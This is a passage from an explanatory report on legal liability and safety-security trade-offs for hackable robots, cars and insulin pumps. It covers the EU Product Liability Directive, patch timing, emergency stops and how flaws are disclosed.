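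A new judge, Yandle, then dismissed the case in *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al* (2020), pointing out that only one of 1.2 million vehicles had been hacked, by two experts in a controlled setting. The owners' expert said that the system should have had more protection, such as intrusion detection, but accepted that a vulnerability doesn't by itself make a product defective. In *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on the narrower ground that the owners had produced no evidence that they overpaid.

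These cases offer a robot maker little protection against an injured worker, because a broken leg is clearly a concrete injury. But they mean that this type of lawsuit rarely pressures a company before someone gets hurt. Goldman summarises the position in *Hackers Could Take Control Of Your Car, But You Can’t Sue Carmakers* as no claim "until there's some tragedy".

Courts have not yet issued a well-known judgment on an injury from a hacked robot, vehicle or medical device. In the closest recent cases, plaintiffs allege malfunctions. *Tesla Assembly-Line Robot Lawsuit Raises Major Safety Questions* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) describes a technician seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker FANUC. He alleges that a robot's arm suddenly released and knocked him unconscious while the robot was being taken apart.

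Proving that a hack caused an injury could be very difficult. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a driver who blamed a faulty Tesla touchscreen for a crash lost her case because she had no expert witness. A worker who suspects a hack would also need an expert, and probably the device maker's logs.

Applying product liability to software is also difficult. US courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, although a Florida court recently did so in a case about an AI chatbot. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) list similar claims in newer lawsuits, including one over a medical device. A robot is plainly a product, but a company that supplied only its VLA model could still argue that the model is not one.

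### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. A fleet service counts as part of a robot if the robot needs it for one of its functions and the robot's maker controls the service. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

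An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" into account, so a vulnerability can make a robot defective. For a device meant to prevent harm, such as the warehouse robot's safety controller, courts must also consider any failure to prevent that harm.

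The Directive makes defects easier to prove. If a robot does not meet a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the type of injury that occurred, such as the Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious interference, the court must presume that the robot is defective. The court must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence as required. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions. They would help a worker in the Tesla driver's position, but the worker would still need some evidence.

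A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software within the maker's control, or from a lack of safety updates that the maker could have supplied. The Directive doesn't require updates, but a maker that leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired may have to pay for the injuries. The Directive's explanatory text makes an exception where the owner doesn't install an update that the maker supplied.

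Under the Directive, once the worker has proved that a defect was a cause of the damage, the maker's liability stays the same even if a third party's act also contributed. The explanatory text gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. In a negligence claim, a court might have to decide whether the hacker broke the chain of causation.

Contracts can't reduce this liability in the EU either. Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes a US case in which a software licence left final responsibility for diagnoses with a clinic, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on that matter. An EU robot maker couldn't use a similar clause against an injured worker. If the robot itself is defective, the maker also couldn't rely on a manual that leaves all security to "qualified personnel".

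Only individuals can claim for their losses, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work, so the logistics company couldn't recover the cost of the crushed shelving. Purely financial loss isn't covered either, so the owners in *Cahen* and *Flynn* would probably have failed here too. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, and routine security updates don't restart that period. A worker injured by a 12-year-old robot would therefore usually need another kind of claim.

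### A flaw and a skipped update

Suppose the maker sells the warehouse robot in January 2028 with a flaw that lets an intruder raise its speed limit. The maker releases a fix in June, but the logistics company doesn't install it. In September, an intruder uses the flaw, and the robot breaks a worker's leg.

The worker has a good claim against the maker under the Directive. The flaw existed at the time of sale, so the maker can't argue that the defect arose later. The skipped update doesn't reduce the maker's liability, because it was a third party's omission. The maker might argue that a robot with a fix available is as safe as people can expect. That argument seems weak when the robot left the factory with the flaw, though courts haven't ruled on it. The worker must still show that the flaw made the robot unsafe, because releasing an update doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

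The Directive doesn't cover the logistics company, which only used the robot, so a claim against it would have to rely on national law, such as negligence or workplace compensation. In most US states, workers' compensation pays regardless of fault and usually prevents an employee from suing the employer for negligence, so the worker would mainly sue the maker.

Where a negligence claim is possible, the company would struggle to defend itself under the Hand formula. If installing the fix would have cost €200 per robot in lost work and cut the chance of an injury by 0.002, it would have prevented an expected loss of €1,000. The company could easily defend a week's delay to test the update in a closed aisle, but not a delay of three months. But if the intruder had struck two days after the release, a careful company might still have been testing the update, so the later failure to install it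 would not have caused the injury.

The table shows how the likely result changes with the facts, assuming that an EU country's negligence rules are similar to those described above.

| What went wrong | Robot's maker | Logistics company |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw at sale, no fix available | Probably liable | Probably not, unless it knew of the danger |
| Flaw at sale, fix available but not installed | Probably liable | Probably liable too |
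| Danger arises after sale, fix available but not installed | Stronger defence | Probably liable |
| No flaw, but the company left a former technician's account open | Probably not liable | Probably liable |

If the device's maker and the logistics company are both liable for a worker's €600,000 loss, many legal systems let the worker collect the full amount from either one. If the maker paid, it could then try to recover a share from the logistics company under national law or their contract. If the logistics company had gone bankrupt, the maker would bear that share instead of the worker. A court may reduce compensation for the injured person's own fault, for example when someone who runs a one-person warehouse skips a security update and is then injured.

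The company that supplied the VLA model could also be liable if a defect in the model made the robot defective. The worker could claim from either that company or the robot's maker. If the maker had used a free, open-source model from a non-commercial project, only the maker would be liable for the model's defects under the Directive.

### Should developers be strictly liable?

Under strict liability, a maker must pay for an injury its product causes even if it was not careless. The European Union defends this rule in the Directive as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The maker knows how the robot works and can spread the cost of injuries among its customers through its prices. The worker has neither advantage, and under a negligence rule may lose the case because nobody can show what a reasonable maker would have spent on security.

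Whether strict liability makes robots safer is less clear. A strictly liable maker would still leave out the €2,000 key switch that prevents €1,200 of expected loss, because paying for the occasional injury costs less. An injured worker would receive compensation, but the robot would be no safer. The safety benefit is that the maker would gain from inventing a €1,000 switch, even if no court would have known that one was possible. The maker also couldn't save money by neglecting precautions that courts find hard to judge, which probably include most of the work of securing an AI model.

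Strict liability without insurance could leave workers uncompensated after the largest attacks, because one hack can injure many people at once. If a false update made 100 robots each injure one person, at €500,000 per injury, the maker would owe €50 million. A small maker would go bankrupt and leave many victims unpaid. The Directive does not require insurance, and it lets member states decide whether to set up compensation schemes for such cases.

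Liability could also discourage innovation, particularly at small software firms. The Directive lets a small firm agree with a robot maker that the maker won't pass on to it the cost of injuries caused by its software. The victim can still claim from both. This is a sensible compromise because it protects the small firm without making the victim pay for that protection.

The Directive also does not make developers liable for every attack. The product must be defective, and a maker can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. AI is likely to make the defence harder to use, because a maker will struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered a flaw that a model can find overnight.

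On balance, the case for holding a developer strictly liable is strong when the developer's own defect lets an attacker injure someone. It is weak when the robot was reasonably secure and the deployer left an account open, because the developer can't control that, and holding the developer liable would give the deployer less reason to be careful.

EU law offers injured people the least help with claims against deployers. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that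 lawmakers remain split over reviving such rules. One Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison fits a robot with a defective safety controller, which the Product Liability Directive already covers, better than it fits a warehouse that ignored an update. In the warehouse case, the worker may still have to prove carelessness using records the employer holds.

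## What if security measures interfere with safety, or are not enough?

A company that fears a lawsuit might add every security measure it can find, but some measures make a device more dangerous. Cockpit doors are a well-known example. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted doors that resist intruders and let the crew override the access controls from inside. In 2015, a co-pilot used such a door to keep the captain out and deliberately crashed an Airbus. IET points out that safety and security both aimed to protect the people on board, and that only the measures conflicted. Some people suggested letting staff on the ground unlock the door or fly the aircraft in an emergency, but the idea made no progress, partly because hackers might have used the same controls.

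Safety and security can also conflict in robots and industrial plants. When a system can't be both safe and secure, its designers typically put safety first, according to *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018). That is usually the right choice, but it leaves the system less secure, and attackers can take advantage of that.

### Emergency stops, doors and valves

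*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) describes a conflict between safety, which favours quick and easy access to equipment, and security, which restricts access through logins. If someone had to spend 5 seconds typing a password before stopping the warehouse robot, it would travel 7.5 metres in that time at 1.5 metres per second. The usual solution is to let anyone stop the robot but require a login to restart it or change its settings. Any visitor can then halt work by pressing the button, but a physical button limits this to people in the building, whereas strangers could stop the Vision 60 over Wi-Fi.

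A wireless stop button is harder to design because the robot has to verify that the signal is genuine. IET warns that encryption can delay messages and is another function that can fail. The warehouse robot travels another 15 centimetres for every tenth of a second of delay. One solution is for the button to send an authenticated "safe to run" message several times a second, and for the robot to stop when the messages stop arriving. An attacker then can't keep the robot running by blocking the signal, but can still stop it by jamming the radio.

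Fire exits must open during a power cut so that people can escape, although a security manager would prefer them to stay locked. A common solution is a door that stays locked from the outside but always opens from the inside with a mechanical bar. A thief already in the warehouse can still leave through it, so the company also needs an alarm and perhaps a camera.

Valves are more difficult because the safe position depends on the process. A valve that relieves pressure may need to open when its controls fail, or the vessel could burst. But an attacker who can force it open might release a toxic gas. Plant designers can use a spring-loaded valve that responds to pressure alone and send the escaping gas to a tank or a flare. The valve then opens without relying on the network, but the plant needs extra equipment and loses some product. IET accepts that some conflicts can only be solved by changing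 the wider design like this, which may raise costs or reduce what the system can do.

### When to install a patch

Security staff want to fix a flaw immediately, while safety engineers want to fix it after careful consideration. IET calls this a culture conflict. An attacker may use the flaw before it is fixed, but a rushed change can create a new hazard. A safety certificate also normally applies only to the software version that the assessor examined, so even a small patch may require a new assessment. A chemical plant might also have to shut down to install the patch.

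Operators usually compromise by keeping the safety controller small and isolated, so that it rarely needs patches, and by using a firewall to shield known flaws until the next planned shutdown. The plant then runs for months with a flaw that outsiders may know about.

Whether to test a security update before installing it depends on how likely an attack is during the delay. Suppose an untested update to the warehouse robots has a 2% chance of causing a dangerous fault, a week of testing would reduce this to 0.2%, and an attack would do as much harm as a faulty update. Testing then avoids a 1.8% risk. If the chance of an attack through the flaw the update fixes is 0.01% a day, a week's delay adds a risk of only 0.07%, so the company should test first. If someone publishes a working attack and the chance rises to 1% a day, the delay adds almost 7%, and the company should install the update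 at once. The break-even point is about 0.26% a day. The logistics company can often avoid the choice by disconnecting the robots from the fleet service during the test, but then it loses a week of normal work.

A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to the risks of hurried patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that companies are racing to repair flaws found by AI tools, and that this work has caused some limited outages and delays. The clearest case is the National Security Agency, whose internal network for classified information went offline on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and said some systems did not "come back up" afterwards. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine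 maintenance.

The other outages are weaker evidence. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan Chase a software bug. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues don't connect it to a security patch. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. The month's outages therefore show that updates can stop important systems, but not how often urgent security patches do so or whether those patches do more harm than the attacks they prevent.

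Waiting to install security patches may also be getting riskier. Google reported in November that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. If so, every robot that hasn't installed a patch is in more danger once the patch is released. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is "not quite as good" at repairing bugs as at exploiting them.

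### Stopping everything at once

A fleet service that can stop every robot can prevent an intruder from injuring people at dozens of sites, but it is also an attractive target. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* describes attacks that trick a safety system into treating a normal situation as an emergency, so that the emergency response itself does the damage.

An incident in Wuhan, China, gives an idea of the consequences. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads. Police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause the next day (Reuters, 2026). They said that nobody was hurt, and the doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out (Reuters, 2026). Other passengers waited for hours, and online videos showed that vehicles had hit some of the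 taxis from behind (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the cars had probably entered a "minimal risk" state after a self-check. That explanation is unconfirmed, and there is no public evidence of an attack. But cars stopped by a hacker would have been just as dangerous to the traffic behind them.

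Operators can protect a remote shutdown the same way as a fleet-wide update, with two approvers and a gradual rollout. If an operator stops 1,000 robots in ten groups, one minute apart, it can cancel a false command before most of them stop. In a real attack, though, the last group keeps running for nine minutes, so each site also needs its own stop button that works without the fleet service.

A car on a motorway reaches a better safe state by slowing down, turning on its hazard lights and pulling over than by stopping immediately. It can do this only if its steering and some of its sensors still work, so the developer has to provide a backup system and protect that too. IET notes that such duplication can give attackers more targets.

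A surgical robot that stops suddenly may leave an instrument inside the patient. Letting the arm go limp could be as dangerous as moving it, so a reasonable response is to hold the instrument still while staff release it and finish the operation by hand. This takes time and requires a trained surgeon in the room. That is a serious limitation for remote surgery, whose main attraction is that it can reach hospitals without one.

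Even a factory robot isn't always safe when it stands still. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, list workers trapped between a robot and a fixed object as one of the two main classes of hazard. They also describe a hand-guided mode, in which the robot supports its own weight and moves only when a person pushes it. This mode could help colleagues free a trapped worker if they can turn it on without a password, but an attacker should not be able to turn it on over the network while the arm holds a heavy carton.

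### Who settles a conflict?

The international guidance on combining safety and security doesn't give a simple rule for these cases. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) explains how to use the main safety standard, IEC 61508, with the industrial security series, IEC 62443. Its central idea is the "security environment", an area in which all relevant security measures "are in place and effective". Safety engineers do their analysis inside that area, assuming those measures work.

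This division of labour lets each team use its own expertise, but there is a risk that nobody checks the assumption. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, called it "inappropriately rash" to rely on a security environment without explicitly trying to find out whether it is complete. Ladkin preferred a European telecommunications standard that requires a list of the threats considered, because a safety engineer can then see which ones are missing. For the warehouse robot, such a list might show that the security team had covered stolen passwords but not misleading signs.

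Separate teams also struggle with conflicting requirements. Ladkin gives the example of an airport terminal that should stay open all night to keep its vending machines available, but should open only when guards are on duty. Each requirement is reasonable, but neither team can resolve the conflict alone. Ladkin asked where the standards required anyone to compare such requirements and resolve conflicts between them. The published IEC report has a clause on trade-off analysis, but the report is guidance, so it doesn't oblige companies to do the analysis.

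IET says the "appropriate authority" in an organisation should resolve genuine conflicts. It adds that safety and security teams often report to different managers, so the lowest-ranking person in charge of both may be too senior to understand the details. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a more practical arrangement, in which the two teams work separately but meet at fixed points to exchange information and make trade-offs. The warehouse could hold such a meeting before each change to the robots' network, software or safety settings, and name one manager to make the decision and record the reasons. That manager needs the power to delay a delivery, because otherwise most conflicts will be decided by what keeps the warehouse on its commercial schedule.

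### Publishing flaws

Researchers and manufacturers disagree about when to tell the public about a security flaw. Manufacturers argue that publication helps attackers, especially when owners can't install a fix quickly. Researchers reply that without a deadline for publication, some manufacturers would never fix flaws, and that owners have a right to know that a machine in their home or warehouse is dangerous.

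The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. SharkNinja finished its overdue repair of a cloud flaw a week after the researcher published. Publication may have hurried the repair, though a single case can't prove this, but it also let anyone read about the flaw during the week it was still open.

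The dispute over how soon to publish a flaw depends largely on whether attackers would find it anyway. Secrecy protects people if attackers wouldn't find the flaw, but if they probably would, it mainly keeps owners from protecting themselves. AI strengthens the case for short disclosure deadlines by making independent discovery more likely, but it also lets attackers turn a published description into a working attack more quickly. For a device that can injure someone, a sensible approach is to tell owners early which models are affected and how to disconnect them, and to withhold the technical details until most devices have the fix. Withholding the details won't protect people for long if attackers can work them out from the patch.

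### Inspecting and changing devices

Researchers have to be able to look for flaws before they can report them. US copyright law generally forbids bypassing the digital locks on software, but since 2016 it has had an exemption for good-faith security research that covers cars and some medical devices. Officials must renew such exemptions every three years. Manufacturers worry that easier access will expose trade secrets and encourage owners to make unsafe changes. But if a logistics company can't have its robots inspected, it has to rely on the manufacturer's claims about their security.

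Letting people read a device's software is much less risky than letting them replace it. A robot maker could let people inspect all of a robot's software, including the safety controller's, while the robot still refuses unsigned updates. Researchers should test their own devices, as the person who found the Shark flaw did, because an experiment on a live fleet could injure strangers.

Insulin pumps show why some owners want more than inspection. In June 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that Medtronic was recalling older MiniMed pumps because someone nearby could connect to them wirelessly and change their settings (FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019)). Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic recalls DIY-favored insulin pumps, citing cybersecurity risks* explains that an attacker could give a patient an overdose or stop the insulin.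 But the same open connection had made the pumps popular with patients who wanted to manage their diabetes better and built automated systems in which a homemade controller adjusted the dose.

A pump could serve both groups if it accepted commands only from a controller that its user had approved by pressing a button on the pump. The user would still bear the risk of mistakes in homemade software, but a stranger in the same room would have no access.

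### When the remaining risk is too high

Sometimes no reasonable set of measures makes a device secure enough. The Public Voice's memorandum has a rule against projects with substantial safety or cybersecurity risks, and it makes no exception for benefits that might outweigh them. The Guidelines themselves are less strict, since they require an adequate evaluation of a system's "benefits, as well as its risks" before anyone deploys it (The Public Voice). That requirement makes little sense if the benefits can never affect the decision.

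The two texts are most consistent if "substantial risks" means risks that remain after the institution has taken precautions. Almost any powerful machine poses a substantial risk without safety controls, and the Guidelines tell institutions to add such controls, not to give up on the machine. This reading does not settle whether a device that still poses a substantial risk is acceptable if it prevents more injuries than it causes.

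In the invented warehouse example, each robot caused 0.0026 accidents a year, or 0.0002 with a key switch that blocks network changes to its safety settings. If people doing the same work by hand would suffer 0.002 comparable injuries a year, the robot without the switch is more dangerous than manual work, and the robot with the switch is much safer. A strict assessor and one who weighs benefits would probably both reject the first robot and accept the second.

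They would disagree if manual work caused 0.004 injuries a year. Even the robot without the switch would then have the lower total, at 0.0026, but that would be a poor reason to deploy it when a practicable measure could prevent most of the remaining accidents. A fair comparison has to include the safest practicable version of the robot, and perhaps a fenced one. Gleirscher and colleagues found that companies often resort to fences, although this gives up many of the advantages of working alongside a robot. Those advantages are mostly commercial, so they shouldn't count as injuries prevented.

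The comparison also depends on the yearly chance of a break-in, which nobody can measure. The robot without the switch is safer than manual work only if that chance is below about 1.6%. The example assumed 1%, so a fairly small improvement in attackers' abilities would reverse the result. IET suggests that when the likelihood is very uncertain and the possible harm is serious, institutions may do better to judge by the severity of the harm alone. It adds that such precaution doesn't mean demanding zero risk.

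An automated insulin pump is a harder case for the strict view because it prevents medical emergencies, even though a hacked pump can kill its user. Suppose, again with invented figures, that automatic dosing prevents 0.02 severe emergencies per user per year and that malfunctions cause 0.002. Attacks would have to injure more than 1.8% of users every year before the pump did more harm than good. The MiniMed recall may have affected 4,000 US patients, according to ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019), and 1.8% of that group would be 72 people a year. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Cybersecurity glitch wreaks havoc on insulin pumps* reports that the FDA knew of no patient harmed through the flaw.

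It is also fairer to weigh benefits against risks for the pump, because its user receives the benefit, bears the risk and can agree to both, while a warehouse worker bears a risk mainly for the company's benefit. An attacker had to be near a MiniMed pump, so one attack could reach only a few patients. A pump that took its doses from an online service would need a much stricter assessment, because one intruder might reach every user at once.

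The FDA's decision to act was still defensible. Medtronic could not adequately repair the old pumps with an update, but it offered patients alternatives, and the FDA advised them to switch to a better-protected model. Patients could therefore keep most of the medical benefit without the known flaw. Taking the pumps away without a replacement would have been much harder to justify. A plan to withdraw a device that people depend on has to include an immediate substitute.

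The Termination Obligation in the Guidelines is stricter than the rule on new projects. An institution must terminate a system if human control of it "is no longer possible", and The Public Voice made no exception for useful systems. A hacker who takes over a system is still a human in control of it, so "human control" is most sensibly read as control by the people responsible for the system. The duty wouldn't apply to a brief loss of Wi-Fi, but it would apply if the logistics company could no longer reliably stop its robots or keep an intruder out.

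For the warehouse, termination is simple but expensive. Staff cut the power, move the robots out of the aisles and pick the goods by hand. For the pump, termination should end the automation but not the insulin supply. The pump could return to a fixed dose rate set by a doctor, while its user checks their blood sugar and takes over. If an attacker could also change that rate, the user would need another pump or injections.
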